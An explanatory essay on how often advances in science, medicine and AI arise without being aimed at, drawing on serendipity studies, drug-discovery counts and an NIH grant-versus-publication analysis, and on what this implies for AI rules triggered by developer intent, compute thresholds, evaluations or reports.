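# How much AI capability progress is unplanned, and whether oversight can catch advances nobody aimed at

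## What it means for an advance to be unplanned

An unplanned advance is a discovery or ability that was not a goal of the work that produced it. Medicine has a longer record of such advances than artificial intelligence (AI) does. In 1986 the drug company Pfizer began work on a compound to relax the blood vessels of people with angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Healthy volunteers in the early trials reported erections. By 1993 the compound looked doubtful as an angina drug, and in 1998 regulators approved it for erectile dysfunction under the name Viagra, as Tzoumas, Farrah and colleagues (2020) recount in *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors*.

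OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-3, its 2020 language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to produce more text). Its researchers found that GPT-3 could write simple computer programs from a short description, although nobody had explicitly trained it to do so, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) noted in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. A more recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model that is unusually skilled at breaking into software. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained it for that skill, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. This matters to people who write rules for AI, because a rule based on what a developer intends may miss capabilities the developer didn't plan.

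### Three questions inside "surprise"

Describing all of these as surprises mixes together three questions that have separate answers. Was the advance a goal of the work? Did anyone predict it, including its rough timing and size? Did the people responsible notice it before it mattered, which for an AI model usually means before release, or at least before somebody used it to do harm?

The cases below are invented. A firm trains a language model to translate contracts. It wants the model to handle Welsh and does not care whether the model can write computer programs.

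| A goal? | Predicted? | Noticed in time? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The firm forecasts Welsh for the spring, and its spring test confirms it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Welsh arrives in the spring as forecast, but the firm skips the test and a customer finds out first. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The firm expects Welsh to take three years. A routine test finds it after three months. |
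| Yes | No | No | The firm gives up on Welsh after some clumsy tests. A customer with a better prompt gets fluent Welsh out of the released model. |
| No | Yes | Yes | An engineer warns that the model will pick up programming from code in its training text. Testers look, and find it. |
| No | Yes | No | The engineer puts the same warning in a memo that no tester reads. Customers discover the programming. |
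| No | No | Yes | Nobody expects programming, but a tester tries it on a whim the week before release. |
| No | No | No | Nobody expects programming and nobody tries it until a stranger does, months after release. |

Programming is an unplanned advance in every row where it appears. An unforeseen advance is one whose arrival, timing or size nobody predicted. Welsh after three months was unforeseen, even though the firm was working towards it. A model's ability is an undetected capability for as long as the firm does not know about it. Planned abilities can also be undetected, as the example of the customer with the better prompt shows.

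A discovery can be predicted and still be unplanned by the people who make it. In *Serendipity*, a study of how researchers come upon things they did not expect, Yaqub (2016) notes that the physicist George Gamow predicted the cosmic microwave background, a faint radiation that fills the universe, about two decades before anyone found it. The people who found it did not know of the prediction and were not looking for the radiation. The Higgs boson was also found long after it was predicted, but in that case researchers were searching for what had been predicted. A forecast is therefore not much use to the people doing the work if it never reaches them.

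An unplanned advance can also become a goal later. Treating erectile dysfunction became a goal for Pfizer once it began trials of its compound for that use, and OpenAI followed up GPT-3's programming ability by deliberately training a model on code, which it called Codex. "Unplanned" therefore describes how an advance first appeared. Very broad goals raise another difficulty, because a developer whose stated aim is "a more capable model" could claim afterwards to have planned any advance. It seems more sensible to ask whether anyone had named the particular ability beforehand.

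### Serendipity, and what it adds to "accident"

An older word for unplanned discovery is serendipity. The English writer Horace Walpole coined it in a letter of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip who kept discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not set out to learn. One of them worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had recently travelled the same road, because the grass was eaten only on the left side, where it was worse. Walpole set a strict condition: "no discovery of a thing you are looking for comes under this description."

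Walpole's definition of serendipity settles two of the three questions, because it requires that the discovery was not a goal and that somebody had the sagacity to notice it. A collection of serendipitous discoveries therefore leaves out those that nobody recognised, which are the ones an overseer has most reason to worry about. The word also implies a happy result, but a new ability in an AI model may not be good for everyone.

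The sociologist Robert Merton, who brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences in the 1940s, thought Walpole's condition too restrictive, since chance often helps people find what they are looking for. The chemist Royston Roberts treated that case separately and called it pseudoserendipity, as Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues (2014) record in *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context*. Merton also described a pattern in which a researcher comes across a fact that is unanticipated (it turns up during work on something else), anomalous (it conflicts with accepted theory) and strategic (it leads to a new theory or extends an old one).

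Yaqub spent six months in Merton's archive, compiled 118 examples, and sorted them into types by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and what sort of problem the discovery solved. In the Walpolian type, researchers looking for one thing solve a different problem. Yaqub puts Viagra in this type. In the Mertonian type, researchers solve the problem they were working on, but by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear, for example, had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

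The remaining two types begin without a definite target. Bushian serendipity, named after the American science administrator Vannevar Bush, solves a problem that already exists. In 1879 Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands and so discovered saccharin. Stephanian serendipity, named after the economist Paula Stephan, solves a problem that comes up later. In 1903 Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask and saw that a dried film inside held the broken pieces together. He later learned how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents, and his discovery led to safety glass.

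Goodyear got what he was after, so his rubber does not count as an unplanned advance here. Fahlberg's case is harder to classify. His research programme gave him a broad remit, but a sugar importer had set it up, so the sweetener he discovered seems closer to the programme's purpose. Yaqub accepts that the boundaries blur like this in practice.

Yaqub describes four mechanisms by which discoveries come about, which are separate from the types of discovery. The discovery of nuclear fission was theory-led. The experimenters had asked a clear question, whether irradiated uranium yields radium, so their unexpected result stood out. Other discoveries are observer-led. A nurse noticed that jaundiced babies near a sunny window recovered faster, and light treatment is now standard. Error-borne discoveries follow from a mistake, as when Barry Marshall, trying to grow bacteria from patients' stomachs,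 left his culture plates in the incubator over Easter. Network-emergent discoveries need several people. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who detected the cosmic microwave background, could make sense of their readings only after they contacted other physicists.

Yaqub thinks each mechanism is necessary to some degree but probably not sufficient alone. A rough statistical check found no clear link between mechanism and type (p = 0.28), but this is weak evidence either way because Yaqub required only that the stories be plausible, and Merton had failed to authenticate many of them. The collection is good evidence that unplanned discoveries vary, but it can't show how common they are.

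The scheme adds to the word "accident" mainly by drawing attention to the circumstances around the accident. Marshall's story illustrates this best. His laboratory assumed that the bacteria belonged to a fast-growing group, so it threw plates away after 48 hours if nothing had appeared. Months of attempts failed. Then plates were left in for five days over Easter, and the bacteria grew. They had been in the samples all along, but the laboratory had been throwing the plates away too soon to see them. The nurse worked in a hospital, where staff watch patients closely and report what they see. Luck played some part in both discoveries, but an institution can change a 48-hour rule or a habit of reporting.

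### How a language model comes by its abilities

Asking the same questions of AI requires knowing when in a model's development anyone states a goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. The first large stage is pre-training. The model is a network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

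The usual measure of a model's error is the loss, which is the average penalty over a large amount of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that actually came next, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For models that OpenAI had trained further on code, Chen and colleagues found that loss was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger had a loss about 26 per cent lower. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The loss is calculated without reference to translation, programming or any other task.

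Developers begin to target named tasks in post-training, the further work they do on the pre-trained model. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it on a smaller set of chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Codex, a fine-tuned model, solved 28.8 per cent of a set of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none.

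Developers can add abilities without changing a model's weights. They can add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a memory, a web browser or other tools and lets it plan and act over many steps. A model equipped this way is called an AI agent. Developers can also spend more computation on each question. When Chen and colleagues gave Codex a hundred attempts at each problem instead of one, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked, the share solved rose from 28.8 to 70.2 per cent. Prompting, tools, extra computation and fine-tuning are all methods of elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do.

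A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, usually something dangerous, under stated conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window, but as models improved it had to move on to harder tests, first capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in breaking into a practice system to retrieve a hidden item) and now simulated attacks with many steps. In a 2026 test, its staff explicitly directed a model to attack and gave it network access, and the result holds for those conditions.

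The stated conditions can also hide an ability that a model already has. GPT-3's score of zero on the 164 problems would, alone, have suggested that it could not program, but it could already write simple programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Evaluations also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test.

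### What sets a rule in motion

Every rule is triggered by some fact, such as a driver's measured speed for a speeding fine or a person's intent on entering a building for a burglary charge. A rule triggered by a developer's stated goals doesn't cover results outside those goals. Suppose a law required a safety review of any model built to find security flaws. A firm building a translation model could truthfully say so and legally skip the review, even if the model turned out to be good at finding flaws.

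Stated goals are also a poor record of what people intend. Yaqub warns that research proposals reflect what investigators thought would win funding, and that mission statements can be too general to mean much. The declared purpose of Pfizer's trials was to test its drug for angina, but the company learned of the drug's unexpected effect from volunteers' reports.

Four kinds of trigger are in use or under discussion:

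- A declared purpose: the rule applies according to what a researcher or maker says the work or product is for.
- A threshold: the rule applies once training compute (the total calculation spent on training) or general capability passes a set level, whatever the purpose.
- A test result: capability evaluations decide whether the developer may release the model, and with what safeguards.
- A report: duties begin when somebody inside the developer, or somebody using the model after release, tells others what it has done.

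A threshold can catch an ability that nobody aimed at if somebody correctly predicted that danger rises with the quantity it measures. Tests and reports don't need that prediction. Tests depend on somebody looking in the right place, and reports depend on somebody recognising what they have seen and passing it on.

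## How often major discoveries in chemistry and medicine were unintended

Measuring how often discoveries are unplanned requires a list compiled for another purpose, such as Nobel prizes, highly cited papers or the drugs now on the market, so Yaqub's collection cannot give a rate. Several researchers have counted the entries in such lists that involved an accident. Their results range from about 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they counted.

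### Counts across the sciences

The largest of these counts, Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026), covers more than 750 major discoveries from every field and period. About one in six, or roughly 125, involved a reported serendipitous moment. The sample includes all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel prize between 1901 and 2022. Krauss added others from leading textbooks and "top 100" lists of great scientists, according to the blog post *Serendipity Revisited* (2026). The one-in-six figure combines all fields, so the rate for chemistry or medicine alone could be quite different.

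A reported moment of serendipity is also an imperfect sign that a discovery was unplanned. Some surprises help scientists reach a goal they already had, as Goodyear's hot stove did, and such cases make one in six too high an estimate of unplanned discoveries. Exploratory research has the opposite effect, because it can produce unplanned discoveries without any surprise. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who shared the 1981 Nobel prize in medicine, set out to learn what cells in the brain's visual cortex contribute to vision. They wondered whether they would find cells that responded to forks or to mountains, according to Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*. Nobody had named the answer in advance, so whatever they found would have been unplanned in the strict sense. Krauss says exploratory work is common among the discoveries with a serendipitous moment, and it is presumably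 common among the others too.

An older estimate is higher. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites an analysis by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who studied 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 inventions. Simonton's summary is that about 25 per cent of the scientific discoveries "relied on chance in some significant way". Chance can play a significant part in reaching something the scientist already wanted, and Simonton has a reason for not separating those cases out. In Simonton's theory the creativity of an idea is

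c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

where p is how readily the idea comes to the scientist at the start, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the scientist knew about that usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. Alexander Fleming was not looking for penicillin when a mould killed the bacteria in one of his dishes. Archimedes was looking for a way to test a gold crown when, in the legend, he got into his bath. Simonton sets p and v to zero for both, so each discovery scores u. The formula has no term for what the person was trying to do. That may be fine in a theory of creativity, but it means the 25 per cent is a rate of helpful chance, which is broader than a rate of unplanned discovery.

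Scientists describing their own work give lower figures. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) mentions a mid-1990s count of commentaries from *Citation Classics*, a series in which scientists looked back on their very highly cited papers. Serendipity came up in 17 of the 205 commentaries (8.3 per cent). A 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers put the rate at 17 per cent. Ross and colleagues attribute their highest figure, 33 per cent, to a 2012 study of drugs, but that study contains figures of 24 and 35 per cent and none of 33.

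### Five answers from one list of drugs

Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, searched three books and one scientific paper on the history of drugs for every story that had both a chance event and somebody astute enough to exploit it. They then looked up each drug in the DrugBank database and kept those that were approved, in clinical use and small molecules (a category that excludes antibodies and other large biological products). That left 84 of the 1,437 approved small-molecule drugs in DrugBank, or 5.8 per cent.

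Of the 84 drugs, 31 began with an incident in a laboratory, such as Barnett Rosenberg's discovery of the cancer drug cisplatin. The other 53 began in a clinical setting. Dimenhydrinate, now sold as Dramamine, was meant to be an antihistamine, but a trial participant noticed that it helped with travel sickness.

Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues then added derivatives, meaning drugs with a similar chemical structure that treat the same condition. Penicillin had 21, and the tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide had 20, including diazepam (Valium). The 263 derivatives raised the total to 347 and the share to 24.1 per cent. The table shows how the share changes with the counting rule, for all drugs and for cancer drugs.

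| What counts | Drugs | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents only | 31 | 1,437 | 2.2% |
| Laboratory and clinical accidents | 84 | 1,437 | 5.8% |
| Both, plus derivatives | 347 | 1,437 | 24.1% |
| Cancer drugs, without derivatives | 13 | 88 | 14.8% |
| Cancer drugs, with derivatives | 31 | 88 | 35.2% |

Three quarters of the 347 drugs are derivatives, so including them quadruples the estimate. They should be excluded here, because a chemist who alters penicillin to get a better antibiotic is making a planned advance, even though it builds on an unplanned one. The 24.1 per cent figure, which other writers tend to repeat, is a rough estimate of how much of today's medicine has an accident somewhere behind it, rather than of how often discoveries were unintended.

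It is a shaky answer even to that question. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues found the derivatives by searching DrugBank for similar structures, but a structural match doesn't show that anyone developed one drug from the other. Dicoumarol, which prevents blood clots, appears twice, once as an accidental discovery and once, under a different spelling, as a derivative of warfarin.

The 5.8 per cent figure may be too low. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues counted the remaining 1,353 drugs as free of accidents at the point of discovery only because four sources contained no account of one, and nobody checked each drug's history individually. The researchers accept this and think the true share is probably larger, because scientists may prefer not to report their accidents.

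They also say that all 53 clinical discoveries were pseudoserendipitous, meaning that somebody accidentally reached a goal they already had. If so, at most the 31 laboratory drugs were unplanned, and the figure would be lower. But this is hard to reconcile with their own description of the 53 as drugs that helped with conditions other than the ones they were developed for. The 53 include sildenafil (Viagra), which Pfizer had been developing to treat angina. It seems more likely that the researchers used "pseudoserendipitous" loosely and that most of the 53 belong in the count.

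Drugs that act on the brain and nervous system make up 17 of the 53, more than any other group. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues suggest this is because compounds that cross from the blood into the brain are difficult to design, and because few laboratory tests model mental illness or pain. When chemists cannot test for an effect in a dish, they depend more on somebody noticing it in a patient.

### Antidepressants before and after 1980

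Antidepressants show how the rate can change within one branch of medicine. The two main families date from the 1950s, and the list of 53 includes the best-known early member of each, iproniazid and imipramine. Iproniazid was a tuberculosis treatment before it became the first of the monoamine oxidase inhibitors, which block an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and related chemical messengers in the brain.

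In *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025) read the original papers, company documents and interviews with the scientists for 20 newer antidepressants. For each drug, they judged separately whether chance revealed its first important property and whether chance revealed its later use. A drug's history could therefore be accidental at both steps, only the first, only the second, or neither.

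Eighteen of the 20 drugs were discovered entirely through planned work, and none entirely by accident. The other two combined planned work with an accident, which came first for moclobemide and second for esketamine. These 20 don't fit López-Muñoz and colleagues' claim that most discoveries in pharmacology are mixed in this way, though it may hold for the older drugs they had studied before.

This method is more careful than searching histories for good stories, because it covers the planned drugs as closely as the others. Classifying the drugs still requires judgement. Fluoxetine (Prozac) counts as planned throughout. Research in the 1960s had shown that imipramine stops nerve cells from reabsorbing serotonin. In 1971 a team at the drug company Eli Lilly set out to find a molecule that did this selectively, without imipramine's toxic effects on the heart. The team knew that diphenhydramine,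 an antihistamine, also interfered with this kind of reabsorption, and it made a series of related compounds. By 1972 it had identified fluoxetine as the most potent and selective of 55. American regulators approved the drug in December 1987.

That account includes no accidents, but imipramine and diphenhydramine are both among the 84 drugs that Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues trace to serendipity, so fluoxetine descends from two accidental discoveries. Their list includes diazepam as a derivative but omits fluoxetine. Any count of drugs descended from accidents depends on how many generations of derivatives it includes, and there is no obvious cutoff.

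The sample also leaves out drugs that were meant for depression but proved useful for something else, because it includes only drugs that doctors ended up using for depression. This excludes one of the main ways an unplanned use could appear. Atomoxetine, for example, started as an antidepressant but worked better for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and won approval for that in 2002, so it is not among the 20.

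López-Muñoz and colleagues give three reasons why accidental discoveries became rarer: chemists now design drugs around known biological targets, researchers spend less time observing patients, and companies rely on double-blind trials, in which neither doctor nor patient knows who is taking the drug. Targeted design plausibly leads to fewer accidents, while less time with patients leaves fewer people in a position to notice one. The low rate could therefore partly reflect a loss of attention, but we can't separate the two effects using this study.

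### Where chance ended and directed work began

Partly accidental discoveries usually have an identifiable point at which the work became deliberate. Pierre-Charles Wyss first made moclobemide in Basel in 1972, in a programme to find drugs that lower fats in the blood. It barely lowered them, but in studies on rats it inhibited monoamine oxidase. From then on the work was deliberate, because researchers already knew from iproniazid what an inhibitor of that enzyme might treat. The developers switched their goal to depression, began clinical trials in 1977 and brought the drug into European practice in 1992. Moclobemide rarely caused the dangerous rises in blood pressure that older inhibitors could cause.

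Sildenafil followed the opposite order and would count, by López-Muñoz and colleagues' criteria, as planned work that led to an accidental discovery. Chance played no further part once Pfizer decided to run trials for erectile dysfunction because of its volunteers' reports.

For both drugs, only a single observation was unplanned, and the planned work took years. The observation was easy to follow up because the people who made it worked for, or reported to, an organisation that could run the next trial.

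Ketamine took much longer to become a treatment for depression. Calvin Lee Stevens synthesised it in 1962, and doctors used it as an anaesthetic from 1970. Interest in its effect on depression began in the 1970s, and López-Muñoz and colleagues trace the discovery to improvements in people taking the drug illicitly. Yet the first pilot study in depressed patients came only in 2000, when researchers found that a low intravenous dose improved symptoms 72 hours later. American and European regulators approved esketamine, one of the molecule's two mirror-image forms, in 2019. López-Muñoz and colleagues blame the delay of more than two decades on ketamine's reputation as a recreational drug, but they date its recreational spread to the mid-1990s, which leaves the earlier part of the delay largely unexplained.

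Doctors gave patients an anaesthetic for about thirty years before anyone ran a trial of its effect on depression. Some people suspected the effect, but nobody with the means to test it did so. The discovery therefore needed both a chance observation and someone able and willing to test it, and the second was perhaps harder to find.

### New instruments as an explanation

Krauss thinks that discoveries attributed to chance follow a pattern, in which somebody uses a powerful new tool for the first time and sees something that nobody could have seen before. An improved microscope revealed cells, and an electrical discharge tube revealed X-rays. Gel diffusion, which makes proteins visible as they spread through a gel, revealed the hepatitis B virus. A new spectrograph, an instrument that splits light into its wavelengths, detected the first planet outside the solar system. The discovery tends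 to come soon after the tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discovery.

Krauss's *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), a book on the same discoveries, reports that the average gap between a tool and the major discovery it made possible fell from 30 years in the 1800s to 21 in the first half of the twentieth century, 10 in the second half, and 6 most recently. Tools that extend human vision led to unexpected discoveries most often, followed by tools that separate substances, such as chromatography.

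If this is right, an advance that nobody planned could still have been predicted in general terms. Nobody who built an early microscope could have known that it would show bacteria, but somebody could have predicted that it would show something new, probably within a few decades. Rules for monitoring the computing power developers use to train AI models rest on a similar idea.

Part of Krauss's argument is hard to dispute. Nobody could have seen cells or bacteria without a microscope, so the odds of discovering them were zero until it existed. The dates of tools and discoveries are also recorded, whereas evidence of a "serendipitous moment" depends on somebody's memory.

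Showing that a discovery required a tool does not show that the tool explains the discovery. Krauss starts from successful discoveries and traces them back to tools. To know how well tools predict discoveries, one would also have to count the tools that led to little. The gap between a tool's arrival and a discovery may also have shrunk because fields now adopt instruments faster than they did in the 1800s. Suppose a field adopts a new kind of instrument every 12 years and discoveries happen at random times. The newest instrument will then be 6 years old, on average, when a discovery happens, even if its arrival had no effect on the timing. More frequent adoption would lower that average.

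Krauss also says that every paper announcing these discoveries, including the planned ones, relied on a new method or tool. For example, a 1971 lecture on a new technique for studying nerve endings influenced the team that made fluoxetine, a planned discovery. A factor present in all major discoveries may explain why they happen, but it can't explain why only some were accidents.

New tools explain discoveries in medicine less well than in astronomy. A rat study revealed moclobemide's effect on the enzyme, and one could call that study a tool. But Pfizer's staff learned of sildenafil's effect from volunteers, and ketamine's effect showed up in people taking it for other reasons. For most of the 53 clinical drugs, the new thing was the drug itself, and its effect was noticed because someone felt different and a doctor listened. If a new drug counted as a tool, almost any discovery would fit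 the explanation.

In The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher Telmo Pievani grants that science is cumulative but questions whether every discovery was "in the air", so that somebody was bound to make it. At some point, he says, particular scientists in particular circumstances saw further than their better-known predecessors. This bears more on who deserves credit than on whether discoveries are predictable, because if several groups have the same new instrument, an outsider can expect one of them to find something without knowing which. Pievani's point is stronger where only one group is looking, or where the finding needs an unusual observer.

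### How far to trust the stories

All the rates above depend on what scientists and historians chose to record, and those choices introduce errors in both directions.

Scientific papers tend to leave accidents out. In the *Citation Classics* count, 17 scientists mentioned serendipity when they looked back on their work, but only five of the 17 original papers explained the accident or gave enough hints to reconstruct it. A researcher who read only the papers would have found a rate of about 2 per cent instead of 8. Historians' accounts can also make a discovery look more planned than it was. López-Muñoz and colleagues introduce moclobemide's class of drugs as the result of efforts to make the older inhibitors safer, then explain that the chemists who made moclobemide were working on blood fats. Both statements may be true of different stages, but a reader who stopped at the first would count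 the discovery as planned.

Popular accounts err the other way, by favoring accidental discoveries. Discover's *The Accidental Inventor* describes how Roy Plunkett, a 27-year-old chemist at DuPont, discovered Teflon in 1938 while trying to make a new Freon refrigerant. A chemist who set out to make a refrigerant and succeeded would have been less likely to get a magazine feature. One of the books that Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues searched is titled *Happy Accidents*, and there is no comparable genre of books about discoveries that went as planned.

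Ross and colleagues describe a publication bias in serendipity stories, in which people tell the stories that end well and call an accident serendipity only if it led to a discovery. The details can also be wrong. Times Higher Education's *Expect the unexpected* (2024) repeats Pievani's account that Osamu Shimomura studied jellyfish out of curiosity, found the luminous protein aequorin by accident and won a Nobel prize in chemistry for it in 2008. The prize was actually for green fluorescent protein, a different protein from the same jellyfish.

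These biases affect some counts more than others. The drug study is the most exposed to embellishment because it took its accidents from collections of stories, although its denominator, from DrugBank, included planned drugs. The scientists wrote the *Citation Classics* commentaries from memory, knowing that others would read them. Krauss's figure of one in six also depends on somebody having reported the moment. The antidepressant study is the least exposed to these biases, but it covers 20 drugs in one field, and López-Muñoz and colleagues admit that they had to rely on the discoverers' papers and memoirs.

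On this evidence, chance seems to have played a noticeable part in between one in twelve and one in four major discoveries. About one in seventeen marketed drugs began with a recorded accident, and the true share could be much higher. The range for major discoveries would be even wider if it included everything exploratory research found that nobody had specified in advance. A sounder measure would compare results with goals that scientists wrote down beforehand, as one study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health has tried to do.

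Methods of this kind cannot count the accidents that nobody followed up. Simonton points out that most bacteriologists of Fleming's time would simply have sterilised the spoiled dish. Even when someone noticed an accident, it was not always pursued. Karl Jansky was working on a radio antenna for Bell Telephone Laboratories when he found that some of the radio waves it picked up came from the centre of the Milky Way. He saw that this might be important and wanted to pursue it, but his superiors thought it had little to do with transatlantic telephone calls and left radio astronomy to others.

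## How often funded research departs from its stated goal

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, keeps a record of what researchers planned to do with each grant and a list of the papers that came out of it. How closely the papers should match the plans has been a political question since the 1940s. Vannevar Bush argued that governments cannot neatly plan medical progress because it often comes from unexpected sources. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted research money tied to social and economic goals. NIH leaders have tended to repeat Bush's argument, while patient groups have lobbied for money for their own diseases.

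In 2008, at Congress's request, the NIH began sorting its grants into a standard list of diseases, conditions and research areas. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) used that list to compare what grants were for with what the researchers published.

### Comparing grants with papers

Aslan and colleagues started with NIH records for 2008 to 2016. They removed, among others, grants that had no categories, grants whose abstracts were too short or too long to classify, and projects that began before 2008. This left 90,962 grants worth $94.1 billion.

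The NIH had already assigned each grant an average of about six out of 283 categories. Nobody had categorised the papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort text, on 90 per cent of the grant abstracts and their official categories. They tested 11 versions on the remaining 10 per cent. For a typical abstract, 80 per cent of the categories assigned by either the NIH or the best version were assigned by both.

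They then ran the program on the papers' abstracts. They counted a category as "unexpected" if the paper had it and the grant did not. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so they repeated the count after merging the 283 categories into 32 groups.

| | 283 categories | 32 merged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
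| The same, allowing for classifier errors | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| The same, allowing for classifier errors | 35% | 30% |
| Papers with no category in common with their grant | 13% | 11% |

To allow for errors, Aslan and colleagues randomly deleted unexpected categories based on how often the program had wrongly assigned each one in testing. Those error rates come from grant abstracts, and the program may make more mistakes on papers because their style is different. In a small check by hand, two reviewers read 38 disease-focused grants and one paper from each, in shuffled order, and classified them using the International Classification of Diseases. They agreed with the automatic method about whether the paper had moved to a new disease in 33 of the 38 cases, which is fairly reassuring.

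Most papers covered something outside their grant's categories, but nearly nine in ten also covered something within them, so both sides of the old argument have some support.

### What counts as unexpected

To see how the measure works, suppose a laboratory wins a grant to study how a gene drives breast cancer. The NIH files the grant under "breast cancer", "cancer" and "genetics", and the laboratory publishes four papers.

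| Subject of the paper | Its categories | Unexpected | Unexpected after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gene in breast tumours | Breast cancer, cancer, genetics | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| The gene in ovarian tumours | Ovarian cancer, cancer, genetics | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Bone loss in patients taking a breast cancer drug | Breast cancer, cancer, osteoporosis, aging | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Brittle bones in the laboratory's older mice | Osteoporosis, aging | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

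Three of the four papers (75 per cent) have an unexpected category, and the unexpected share averages 46 per cent. Merging the two cancers into one group and osteoporosis and aging into another lowers these figures to 50 and 38 per cent.

These scores measure changes in subject, which have little to do with surprise. Doctors already know that some breast cancer drugs weaken bones, so the third paper may have confirmed what everyone in the laboratory expected. The first paper could be more surprising. If it found that the gene suppresses tumours instead of driving them, it would still score zero, because its subject had not changed.

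The scores don't measure importance either, but influential papers seem to leave their grant's subject about as often as ordinary ones do. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most heavily cited papers, down to the top 1 per cent, their results changed by at most 1.4 per cent.

Joint funding probably inflates the count of unexpected results. The study covers 1.25 million grant-paper pairs but only 715,961 different papers, so the average paper appears with about 1.7 grants. If a laboratory with a cancer grant and another with a diabetes grant write a paper together about both diseases, it counts as unexpected twice, once for each grant, even if the laboratories had planned it.

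Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may have expected a category that the study labels "unexpected". Their preprint had a more literal title, *Cross-category spillovers in medical research* (2023). Some of these spillovers are surely unplanned advances, but the study cannot show how many.

### Why targeted calls did not keep research on target

Most NIH grants begin with a researcher's idea. For some, an NIH institute instead picks a narrow area, sets money aside and issues a request for applications. Papers from these targeted grants were 4.4 percentage points more likely than papers from other grants to include an unexpected category, or 4.7 points after merging, even though the institute had chosen the area in advance. Both figures are adjusted for the grant's size, number of categories, awarding institute and starting year, and for the time it took to produce the paper.

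Part of the gap arises because targeted calls fund many large cooperative projects. When Aslan and colleagues adjusted for grant type, the gap shrank to less than 3 points. When they looked only at the NIH's standard research grants, it was about 3 to 4 points.

Another possible reason is that proposals reflect what applicants think will win funding, which is why Yaqub distrusted them. A researcher who studies inflammation might apply for Alzheimer's money because it is available. Later papers on inflammation would then look like departures from the grant, although the researcher had intended to write them all along. Aslan and colleagues did not test this, and they call their results descriptive rather than causal. But the results count against the idea that a funder can keep researchers on a subject simply by naming it in the call.

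### From grants to drugs

Papers are an early product of research, and a change of subject may matter more if it carries through to a treatment. Bhaven Sampat, one of Aslan's co-authors, had studied this question earlier. Sampat and Yaqub treat serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact", and so as something to be tested.

Many NIH institutes specialise in particular diseases. In a 2014 working paper, Sampat compared the disease area of the institute that awarded each grant with that of the resulting papers, then traced the papers through the patents that cited them to marketed drugs. According to Mark McKenna's review in the online law journal Jotwell, between 50 and 60 per cent of the papers fell outside the funding institute's main disease area, and nearly half of the drugs had a link to a grant in a different area.

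Sampat found a lower share among drugs whose patents belonged to the NIH-funded researchers themselves. About 30 per cent of these drugs came from basic research grants with no disease focus. Of those that traced back to a disease-focused grant, 23 per cent were first approved for a disease in a different area. This is probably a better measure of how often a project's own result ended up in a different disease area than the figure of nearly half, which may mostly reflect the usefulness of research across many areas, since a patent can cite a paper just for a laboratory technique.

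McKenna raises the same doubt about applicants following the money, and adds that some institutes fund research on several diseases, so a mixture of results is unsurprising. McKenna still thinks a significant part of the spillover is very likely serendipitous.

### Major advances and the proposals behind them

The National Science Board (1977), which governs the US National Science Foundation (NSF), worked backward from important advances to ask what the money behind them had been for. It asked 119 scientists in astronomy, chemistry, earth sciences and mathematics to list the most significant advances since about 1955. Sixty-seven replied with lists, and the Board kept the 85 advances that at least two of them named. Its staff then telephoned the investigators.

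The facts could be established for 65 advances. In 28 cases (43 per cent), the funding proposal had explicitly mentioned the expected advance. Another 26 (40 per cent) came from broad funding for the general area. The remaining 11 (17 per cent) had nothing to do with the reasons given for the funding. In chemistry the corresponding numbers were five, seven and two, which are too small to support much of a conclusion about the field.

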